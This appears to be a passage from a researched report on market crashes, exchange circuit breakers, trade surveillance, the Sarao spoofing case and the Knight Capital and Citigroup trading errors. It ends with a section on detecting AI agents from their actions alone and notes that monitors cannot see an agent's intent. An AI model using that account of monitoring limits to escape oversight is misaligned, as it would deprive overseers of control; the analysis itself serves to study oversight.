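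A market is fragile when its liquidity is low, and an observer can estimate current liquidity from the standing offers in the order book. But a crash also requires someone to send the order that triggers it, and market data may not show any sign of that decision until the selling starts. On 8 June 2011, natural gas futures in New York fell 8.1 per cent and recovered within seconds. Newspapers reported that the cause might have been a mistyped order or a faulty algorithm. VPIN was low beforehand, and Easley and colleagues accept that it could not have warned of such an event.

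Even a perfect measure of fragility would predict crashes poorly. Suppose a huge, careless sale happens on one day in 200, and causes a crash half the time in a fragile market but only 1 per cent of the time in a normal one. The chance of a crash is then 0.25 per cent on a fragile day and 0.005 per cent on a normal day. A crash is fifty times as likely on a fragile day, but if every fragile day set off an alarm, no crash would follow 399 out of 400 alarms.

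Such a measure is more useful to someone who is about to trade, or who can take an easy precaution. At 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, all the standing offers to buy E-minis were together worth less than the amount the fund company planned to sell. Anyone with access to the order book could have worked out that a quick sale of that size would be dangerous, but only the company knew it was about to start one.

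## How well do exchange circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker lets an exchange stop trading during a crash it could not predict. The breaker only compares the current price with an earlier one, so it works even on a program that nobody outside its firm has seen. But a falling price looks much the same whether the cause is a malfunction or bad news. The breaker also can't act until the price has moved, and by then the damage has begun.

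### Halts, bands and auctions

The bluntest circuit breakers stop a whole market. All US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, though neither rule applies from 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. Exchanges adopted these thresholds after the older ones did not trigger on 6 May 2010. According to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), by the US share exchange IEX, the consensus was that a halt would have been better that day.

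A second design limits the price of each share separately. The LULD Plan (short for "limit up-limit down") is a rulebook that all US share exchanges follow. It works in four steps:

1. Two data processors calculate a reference price, which is the average price of the share's trades over the past five minutes. They update it only when the new average differs by at least 1 per cent.
2. They set a band around it. For shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for the rest. No exchange may complete a trade outside the band.
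3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell reaches the bottom of the band, or the highest bid reaches the top, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading can continue at prices inside the band.
4. If traders have not filled or cancelled those orders after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere. It may extend the pause by another five minutes.

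Most European exchanges use volatility auctions. Before completing a trade, the exchange's computer checks the price against two ranges, a narrow one around the last trade price and a wider one around the last auction price. If the price is outside either range, continuous trading stops for a few minutes. Traders can still enter and cancel orders while the exchange displays the price at which the most shares would trade, and trading resumes at that price. The auction ends at a random moment, so nobody can time an order for the last instant.

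### One share meets its band

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25, so its band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose a program starts selling the share heavily at 11 a.m.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Heavy selling starts at $25 |
| 11:00:20 | The lowest offer reaches $23.75 and the limit state begins |
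| 11:00:35 | Shares are still on offer at $23.75, so the pause begins |
| 11:05:35 | The main exchange tries to restart trading with an auction |

If buyers had taken every share on offer at $23.75 within the 15 seconds, trading would not have paused. With or without a pause, nobody could have sold at $20, let alone at one cent, as happened with Accenture shares in 2010.

A slower fall can avoid triggering the rule because the band moves with the price. If the price falls steadily and trades arrive evenly, the five-minute average lags the price by about two and a half minutes. A share losing 1 per cent a minute would then be about 2.5 per cent below its average, and perhaps 4 per cent below the reference price, which is updated with a delay. The share could lose 10 per cent in ten minutes without reaching the band's lower limit.

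The market-wide thresholds would catch a slow fall, because they are measured from the previous day's close. They are weaker against a sudden fall that starts well above that close. If the S&P 500 is up 2 per cent when a crash begins, it must lose almost 9 per cent before trading stops.

### Ten thousand pauses a year

The LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025. Of these, 10,763 (11.1 per cent) turned into pauses, about 43 every trading day. The 15-second wait before a pause therefore prevented almost nine out of ten possible pauses.

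With about 10,800 securities covered, this comes to one pause per security a year. The roughly 1,000 large-company shares had only about 100 pauses in total, and most of the rest were in smaller companies' shares. Seventeen per cent of the pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the day, which make up 4 per cent of trading time.

These figures do not give a false-alarm rate, because the committee does not record which pauses were needed. The committee concluded that the bands required no adjustment, but the number of pauses is weak evidence for that, since most of them could have averted crashes or most could have interrupted ordinary trading.

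### Pauses caused by mistakes

Some pauses were false alarms. The first US circuit breakers for individual shares began as a pilot in June 2010, weeks after the flash crash. They paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Any completed trade could trigger a pause, so a single mistaken order could cause one. The first pause, in shares of the Washington Post Company on 16 June, followed trades at about twice the going price. The exchange then cancelled those trades.

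Price bands removed this kind of false alarm, because a trade at twice the going price can no longer take place. The exchanges proposed the bands in April 2011 to replace the pilot, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

The price bands faced their most severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. By 9:45 a.m., more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 had traded at least 10 per cent below the previous close, according to the SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day, nearly 30 times the daily average for 2025.

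Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an SEC commissioner's estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85 per cent of the pauses. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the funds' underlying securities did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, because of safeguards meant to prevent a crash. Arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The pauses then made arbitrage even harder, because nobody could trade a paused fund.

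Delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, although the companies in that index are listed on Nasdaq and were not subject to the New York exchange's delays.

Many of the pauses delayed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. The rule based each band on recent prices, so once a fund had traded at an absurdly low price, a return to a sensible price looked like another violent move. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share. According to the fund company Global X, they also began to use the previous day's close, instead of the midpoint between the first bids and offers, as the first reference price when a share had no opening trade.

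### Selling before the doors close

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave the standard argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Some traders have to sell by a certain time, and would normally spread out their sales to avoid pushing down the price. As the price nears the threshold, they risk being unable to sell at all, so they sell sooner.

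Suppose rushing its sales costs a fund 0.5 per cent of the value of its shares, while being caught by a halt would cost 5 per cent. The fund should rush once the chance of a halt exceeds 10 per cent. But its sales lower the price and raise that chance, so another fund that would have waited until the chance reached 15 per cent may now sell too. If it does, the breaker has created the kind of feedback loop it is meant to interrupt.

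*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, derives the effect in a market where nobody faces a deadline. In the model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to hold more shares, and sell some whenever the price falls so that they can always repay. They could not sell during a halt, and bad news might leave them owing more than they own, so they have to clear their debts before trading stops. The pessimists end up with the shares, which they will buy only at a lower price.

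As a result, prices near the threshold are lower, more volatile and more likely to reach it than they would be without a breaker. Anyone who chooses a threshold using prices from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it triggers, because traders were not yet reacting to it. The basic model leaves out faulty programs and mistyped orders, so it captures the harms of a halt more fully than the benefits.

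### Four days in China

China seems to be the clearest real example. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

| Date | 5% halt | Trading resumes | 7% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:27 p.m. | about 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:57 a.m. | about 9:59 a.m. |

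On 7 January, trading lasted about 14 minutes in total. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker, which had been in force for four trading days. The commission's spokesman said that some investors had traded early as the index neared the threshold, which pushed it there faster, and that the rule was doing more harm than good.

The thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do it in the first minutes after trading resumed. The US thresholds leave six points between the first halt and the second.

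But the Chinese market had other reasons to fall, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. It also kept falling after the breaker was removed. The CSI 300 lost about 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January. Neither fall reached 7 per cent, which is consistent with the breaker having made things worse, though two days are too few to prove it.

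Other evidence is mixed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that trading calmed as prices approached China's limits on how far a single share may move in a day. Those limits long predate the 2016 breaker. The paper also cites research on the Tehran exchange that found a magnet effect, in which institutional investors played a larger part than others.

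Researchers struggle to separate the magnet effect from an ordinary fall. Whatever drove a price down close to a threshold may still be pushing it down, so faster selling near the threshold does not show that the threshold is responsible. Some exchanges try to avoid the magnet effect by keeping the limits secret. Deutsche Börse, for example, has not published the exact width of the corridors that set off its volatility auctions, so traders cannot tell how close a halt is.

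### March 2020

The US market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. These were its first halts since 1997.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March, the index was down 7 per cent about a second after the market opened. On three of the four days, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The halts may still have worked, because they are not meant to prevent a justified fall, and investors had good reason to think companies were worth less than the day before. The index did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days.

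The SEC asked the exchanges to study these events, and the resulting *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) reached a similar view. Its researchers found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed and that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

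Both studies come from organisations that run exchanges or represent them. The abstract of *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is also broadly favourable, but it reports that volatility and the bid-ask spread rose immediately after markets reopened. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and it is a cost to traders. However, trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The paper also found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times, even though the halt had a fixed length.

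The magnet effect may have been weak in March 2020 partly because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had hardly any time to see the threshold approaching and sell ahead of it.

### South Korea in 2026

US shares did not reach the first threshold in April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 6 per cent in one day over new tariffs. South Korea's exchange has used its breakers far more often. When futures on its main index move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading (automated trading in baskets of shares) for five minutes. Koreans call this a sidecar. If the main index, the Kospi, falls 8 per cent and stays there for a minute, all trading in its shares stops for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction. A 15 per cent fall triggers a second halt, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market.

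*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the exchange had triggered 49 sidecars on the Kospi in 2026 by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. It counts another 32 on the Kosdaq, a market for smaller companies. On 6 November, the exchange halted trading at 9:03 a.m. with its tenth full circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

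A halt may change little, as trading on 28 July shows. The Kospi was down 8.04 per cent when trading stopped, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The exchange had already imposed a sidecar that morning. The index finished the day down 10.84 per cent, about 3 per cent below its level at the halt, and the next day it fell far enough to trigger the breaker again, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026).

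The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026) reported that the Kosdaq triggered a circuit breaker on 15 October, then regained more than 5 per cent the next day, enough to trigger a sidecar. A quick rebound might mean that the halt was needless because the fall would have reversed anyway, or that the halt gave buyers time to return.

Most of these alarms followed news that investors could reasonably act on, such as a US election result that threatened spending on data centres. If the danger is programs driving one another's sales, many of the alarms were probably false. The price trigger cannot distinguish that kind of selling from a reasonable response to news. Im points out that it also cannot distinguish a threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and share prices, or from the effect of one large program trade.

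### Do pauses calm trading?

Exchanges pause trading in individual shares often enough for researchers to compare many cases. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used Nasdaq order books to separate the effect of a pause from that of the price move that triggered it. They found that pauses tended to break the price trend and helped the market find a new price, because traders used the time to revise their orders. But pauses also increased volatility and widened bid-ask spreads after trading resumed. The rule also changed how traders behaved when they expected a pause.

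A pause can lead to a better price and still be followed by rougher trading. It collects orders that would otherwise have arrived one after another, so the auction price reflects more people's views. When trading restarts, many traders must adjust at once, and market makers charge more because they are unsure what comes next. A regulator who wants to stop a runaway price may accept the rougher trading, but it counts against the pause if the goal is to calm the market.

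*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study from the European Union's markets regulator, found lower volatility after interruptions in Europe, although spreads widened there too. Differences in design, in the periods studied, and in how long after the pause the researchers measured may each explain part of the disagreement with Hautsch and Horvath.

Pauses also affect securities that are still trading. In Subrahmanyam's model, some traders move to a smaller market when the main market has a breaker and the smaller one does not. *Single Stock Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (James Brugler and Oliver Linton, 2014) examines effects across shares during the turbulent July and August of 2011. Suspending one large company's share reduced the spread of erratic pricing to other large companies' shares when the market was falling, but increased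 it when the market was rising. A longer auction made later trading in the suspended share worse if its price had been falling.

So a pause can protect the rest of the market while harming the share it stops. The funds of August 2015 show that it can also damage prices elsewhere if traders need the stopped securities to value others.

### What would have happened without the halt?

Calmer trading after a halt is poor evidence that the halt caused the calm. Circuit breakers trigger when trading is most volatile, and extreme volatility usually subsides, so trading would often be calmer afterwards even if halts did nothing.

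Market-wide halts are the hardest to judge because every share stops trading, leaving none for comparison. Comparing countries does not help much. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that in the crash of October 1987, countries with strict breakers, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest losses. Their markets may have fallen for unrelated reasons, and might have fallen further without breakers.

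In 2025, 86,000 limit states in single shares ended without a pause because buyers turned up or sellers cancelled within 15 seconds. Those shares were probably in less trouble to begin with than the shares that were paused, so comparing the two groups would make pauses look more harmful than they are. Brugler and Linton had a better comparison because the length of London's auctions varied for reasons unrelated to the shares' condition. That let them estimate the effect of a longer pause, which is a narrower question than whether to pause at all.

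Simulations can rerun the same crash with and without a breaker, but the results depend on assumptions about how traders behave. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used an artificial market hit by mistaken sell orders. Price limits and trading halts worked about equally well when they had the same width and time span. Price limits did worse when they moved down faster than traders cancelled old orders, because unsold shares piled up at each successive limit and blocked the recovery. The simulation covered only mistaken orders in a single share, and its traders did not try to sell ahead of a halt.

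### Small stops before large ones

The harm from a needless halt depends mostly on how much trading it stops. At five minutes each, all the single-share pauses of 2025 removed about 54,000 minutes of trading in individual securities. One 15-minute halt of the whole market removes about 160,000. It also prevents investors from trading any other US share to raise cash or reduce their risk. A late halt can do far more harm than either, but only if an earlier one would have stopped the fall.

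With graded responses, an exchange can act early with the least disruptive stop, a price band, which blocks only trades at extreme prices. Trading pauses only if the imbalance outlasts the 15-second limit state that follows. The whole market stops only after a broad fall. In South Korea, the exchange had imposed 81 sidecars on its two markets by late September but only ten full circuit breakers by early November.

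However, if the steps are too close together, the first prompts investors to rush to sell, as may have happened in China. Small stops also do more harm when many happen together. A five-minute pause in one fund hardly matters, but when hundreds of funds paused repeatedly on the same morning, investors were left with few reliable prices.

A pause also helps only if buyers can arrive during it. US exchanges are preparing to trade shares through the night, when there are fewer traders, and new protections for those hours are due to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands 20 per cent above and below the day's closing price or the last evening trade, whichever gives the wider limit. A share that closed at $25 and last traded at $24 in the evening could move between $19.20 and $30. The bands stay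 fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause. If orders keep arriving outside the bands, the share's main exchange can halt the share, which then stays halted until the night session ends.

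## What does market surveillance catch, and how late?

A circuit breaker stops trading without identifying whose orders moved the price. Market surveillance is meant to identify those traders from records of orders and trades. It can follow each participant separately and examine orders that never led to a trade, so it catches things that a price trigger would miss. But the records that cover several markets are at least a day old when regulators see them, and a case can take years.

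### From an order to a case

Surveillance starts with software that compares orders with known patterns. A simple rule might flag any account that places very large orders and cancels nearly all of them while trading in the opposite direction. A learned model scores each account by how closely its trading resembles past cases. An analyst reviews the alerts and closes those with an innocent explanation. If an alert still looks suspicious, the exchange can question the trader or the trader's broker, punish a member under its own rules, or refer the matter to a regulator. The regulator can demand documents and bring a case, sometimes alongside criminal prosecutors.

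Each US exchange has to police its own members, but a trader can spread a scheme across several exchanges so that none of them sees the whole pattern. For this reason, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, has long combined brokers' reports with records from exchanges that pay it for regulatory services.

European law relies more on the firms. Article 16(2) of the Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that arrange or execute trades to look for suspicious orders and report them to the national regulator. A broker knows its own customers well, but if a customer splits orders between two brokers, each sees only some of them. The system also depends on every firm monitoring orders properly. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, fined Citigroup's London broker £12.6 million for breaching this article after finding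 significant gaps in its trade surveillance (*Final Notice*, 2022).

### A record of every order

In 2010, SEC staff needed months to reconstruct the flash crash from dozens of incompatible sources. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of trading in US shares and share options. In July 2024, the exchanges reported that it was fully working.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes a system in which exchanges and brokers report every step of an order, including its origin and any routing, change, cancellation or trade. A central processor links these reports, so a regulator can follow one order through several brokers and exchanges. Each customer also has a code number that stays the same across brokers.

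| Deadline (New York time) | Stage |
|---|---|
| Day 1 after the trade, 8 a.m. | Exchanges and brokers report their data |
| Day 1, noon | The processor tells them about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw, unlinked data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Corrections are due |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

A six-day delay is much shorter than several months, but it is still far too long to interrupt a crash. Exchanges can watch their own orders live, but the combined view across exchanges, which would show behaviour that no single exchange can see, becomes available only later.

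The audit trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, compared with the 58 billion per day originally expected. At this volume, a rule that wrongly flagged one event in a billion would produce about 600 false alerts a day.

Running costs also far exceeded the plan. The SEC estimated them at $55.8 million a year in 2016, but the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. In July 2025 a federal court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement for the system after a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC and the exchanges then made several cuts, and the 2026 budget is $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) lists shorter data storage and less processing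 among the changes the SEC approved in March 2026.

Another change, made for privacy, makes it slower to identify who placed an order. Since January 2026, the audit trail no longer has to include customers' names and addresses. Regulators can still follow a customer's code number from broker to broker, but they must ask a broker whose it is. The older electronic system for such requests covers only completed trades, so investigators have to match its results with the cancelled orders in the audit trail.

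On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the whole system from the 29 exchanges and associations now running it, and funding it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most firms' clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two clocks that met this standard could still differ by 100 milliseconds, which is too much to establish which market moved first in an event like the flash crash.

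The audit trail does not cover futures. It would therefore have recorded none of the E-mini orders in the best-known case of spoofing.

### Five years to stop one trader

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. The orders make other traders believe that many people want to sell (or buy), so the price falls (or rises). Navinder Sarao did this from his home in London with modified off-the-shelf software.

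The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes layering, Navinder Sarao's main method. His program placed four to six large orders to sell E-minis at once, usually at least three price steps above the best offer. It moved the orders by the same amount as the market price, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. On the days the CFTC examined, he cancelled more than 99 per cent of them. The price tended to fall while the program was running and recover when he switched it off. He made money by selling before the price fell and buying before it recovered.

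Sarao's orders ranged from 200 to 900 contracts, while the average order in a sample was for seven, according to *Criminal Complaint* by the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015). On 4 May 2010, Sarao accounted for 42 per cent of order changes in the E-mini, measured by the number of contracts. Other traders could not tell that one person was responsible for so much of this activity, but the exchange could, because every order carried a code identifying the trader.

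| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | The CME contacts Sarao about orders he enters and cancels before trading opens |
| June 2009 | He asks a software company for a function that cancels an order "if the market gets close" |
| 23 March 2010 | The CME alerts his broker to 1,613 error messages in five minutes |
| 6 May 2010 | The CME writes to him that orders before the opening must be genuine; the flash crash happens the same day |
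| July 2010 | Eurex, a German exchange, asks whether he enters and deletes orders automatically; he denies it |
| May 2014 | He answers questions from the FCA, which is acting for the CFTC |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest him and the US charges become public |

In March 2010, the CME noticed the error messages within minutes. They probably meant that other traders were trying to accept orders that Sarao had already cancelled. His broker's compliance staff quickly found that he was using an automated program and deleting a "huge amount of orders a second". A colleague told him that this was not allowed. Sarao apologised and claimed that he was only showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day.

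Almost all of the delay came after the alarm, when the authorities took another five years and one month to arrest him. According to the CFTC, he traded E-minis on at least 800 days between April 2010 and April 2015, probably spoofed on most of them, and made about $40 million. He was still trading two weeks before his arrest.

Some of this delay had legal causes. Congress first banned spoofing by name in a law passed in July 2010, and the criminal complaint's spoofing charge concerns a single day in March 2014. The complaint charges his trading around the flash crash as fraud and price manipulation instead.

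In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days and trying to do so tens of thousands of times. He had faced up to 380 years in prison. *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that a judge gave him one year of home detention because he had helped the government find other market cheats.

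### His part in the flash crash

The 12 days included 6 May 2010, and prosecutors argued that Sarao had contributed to the crash. His layering program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. His sell orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders during that period, while the E-mini fell 3.6 per cent. By the end, they were nearly as large as all the buy orders in the book combined. Terence Hendershott, a finance professor who analysed the data for the CFTC, also concluded that the program had contributed to the crash, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*.

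The timing suggests that Sarao's orders contributed to the crash more than that they directly triggered it. He cancelled the layered orders about a minute before the plunge began, although he continued to place and cancel other large orders until 2:45. The same program had run for more than three hours on each of 27 April, 4 May and 5 May without causing a crash. He made about $879,000 on 6 May, the day of the crash, which was close to the roughly $877,000 he made on 4 May.

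Traders who saw his orders may have become more reluctant to buy, leaving fewer buyers for the fund company's sale. He would then be one of several causes, as the prosecutors argued. This fits with the view of Aldrich and colleagues, who thought it very unlikely that he caused the crash alone.

Studies that used only completed trades could not have found his part in it, because the layered orders never traded.

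### Why orders rarely prove intent

Cancelling an order is legal, and market makers do it constantly as prices change. Spoofing is illegal because the trader never meant to trade, but order records don't show intent.

Statistics can show that a trader seldom completes orders, but not why. Suppose ordinary traders complete 5 per cent of their orders and a spoofer completes 1 per cent. In 500 orders, that is about 25 trades against five, a difference a computer can easily detect. But an honest trader who wanted to sell only after a sudden price jump would also place orders above the market and cancel most of them. Sarao gave this explanation to the FCA in 2014, saying he wanted to "catch any blips up/down in the market".

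The prosecutors therefore used evidence from outside the order book. Sarao had asked for the cancelling function in emails, which contradicted his claim that he entered and deleted every order by hand. One broker's records showed that he used one program for over 99 per cent of his layered orders and a different one for almost all his others. A trader who wanted all his orders to be filled would have little reason to separate them.

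An AI agent's closest equivalents to those emails are its instructions and written reasoning, which an outside monitor cannot see. The monitor can still describe what the agent did and measure the effect, which may be enough to justify suspending the agent. Imposing a penalty that depends on intent would require access to the agent's internals.

### Learning only from those who were caught

Learned surveillance models need examples of manipulation, and those examples come from traders whom investigators have already caught. The training data labels all other trading as harmless, including trading by manipulators nobody has noticed.

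Sarao's record shows how large this error can be. Prosecutors' analysts examined almost 400 of his trading days and found layering on about 63 per cent of them. A model trained on those days before his arrest would have classified layering as normal.

The missing labels also distort the model's test results. Suppose that 100 traders are manipulating a market and investigators have caught 20 of them. A model flags 18 of those 20 and ten of the other 80. Its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but its true rate is 28 per cent. The test would also count the ten new discoveries as false alarms, and adjusting the model to stop flagging those traders would make it worse.

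A detector that looks for unusual trading needs no labels, and it would easily have flagged an account responsible for 42 per cent of all order changes. But unusual trading is often legal, so an analyst must still decide which cases to pursue. And if someone manipulates a market every day for years, the manipulation becomes part of the detector's baseline.

### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

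Staff should find it easier to act on an alarm about a malfunction, because they don't have to establish intent. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how staff failed to act on one on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The old function split customers' orders into smaller ones. It had originally stopped when an order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that made it stop.

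Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the order-sending software and the old function before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up several billion dollars in unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million.

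Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening. The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from. Knight had no rules about when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

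An outsider could have seen that something was wrong, because in 37 of the shares the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. An exchange that saw this could have called the firm, but Knight's own staff already knew about the problem and did not stop it.

### 711 warnings at Citigroup

Citigroup's London broker had many more controls than Knight, but no one read all the warnings they produced. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

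The trader checked one field on the screen, which should have shown the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the system had multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 of the warnings were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the others with one click. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

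| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | The team that monitors such orders goes on planned leave and hands over to another desk |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and selling begins |
| About 9:01 | An index of European shares outside the UK is down just over 4 per cent |
| 9:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 9:10 | The trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | A separate control team sends an email about the alerts |

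Within seconds, the covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders, but it did not escalate them. Its staff had noticed the fall in the market, but they were calling other trading desks and reading news services to find the cause. The control team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Nobody answered the control team's email, and the team followed up four hours later.

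Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. The two regulators later fined it almost £62 million in total.

One of the failures involved a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level at the start of the order. Citigroup raised the limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made large moves common, and did not review it afterwards. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the old limit would have suspended more.

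The automatic controls still did far better than the people. They blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion before the trader cancelled the order, without anyone having to read an alert. Citigroup's New York desk had used another control since 2013, a limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which would have stopped the whole order. London added one 11 days after the accident.

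### What a late answer is worth

Surveillance works best for harm that continues or recurs. The CME's alert about Sarao came 44 days before the flash crash. If his broker had closed his account then, he could not have contributed to the crash or continued manipulating the market for years afterward, unless he had found another broker. Records that arrive the next day can only help explain a single accident like Citigroup's, in which most of the fall took five minutes.

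Trading records can explain a crash well in hindsight because they identify the participants. Years after the 2010 flash crash, analysts could reconstruct more than 19,000 replacements and changes to the orders that Navinder Sarao had layered that afternoon. Such a reconstruction depends on a code that ties every order to a trader, and most AI agents on the open web have no equivalent code.

Naming people also deters them if they expect to be caught. If a scheme earns $1 million and one such scheme in five leads to a case, the penalty must exceed $5 million for the scheme to lose money on average. A long delay weakens deterrence further. Sarao received several warnings from exchanges in 2009 and 2010, and none of them carried a penalty, so he had reason to think he could continue.

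Deterrence can make firms prepare for errors such as typing in the wrong field, though it cannot stop traders from making them. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and it used this rule against Knight. The checks have to run inside the firm, because by the time an outsider sees an order, someone may already have traded against it.

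## How well do detectors work when they see only what AI agents do?

Exchanges have spent decades tuning their surveillance on orders that all have the same few fields. Detectors for AI agents are much newer. Most of the tests date from 2026 and used simulated agents, so the researchers knew when the trouble began, which nobody knows on the open web, and could count false alarms and missed events.

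### Mapping agents by their answers

Bridgeford and Helm, who questioned 99 simulated members of Congress at 14 dates, wanted to know whether an agent had changed between one date and the next. Comparing answers word by word would not work, because a language model words the same opinion differently each time. Their method has five steps:

1. Put the same questions to every agent at each date, and repeat each question 25 times.
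2. Turn each answer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. A separate program does this, and it gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
3. Average the 25 vectors for each question.
4. Measure the distance between every two sets of averages, whether they come from two agents or from one agent at two dates.
5. Draw a map with a point for each agent at each date, so that distances on the map match the measured ones as closely as possible.

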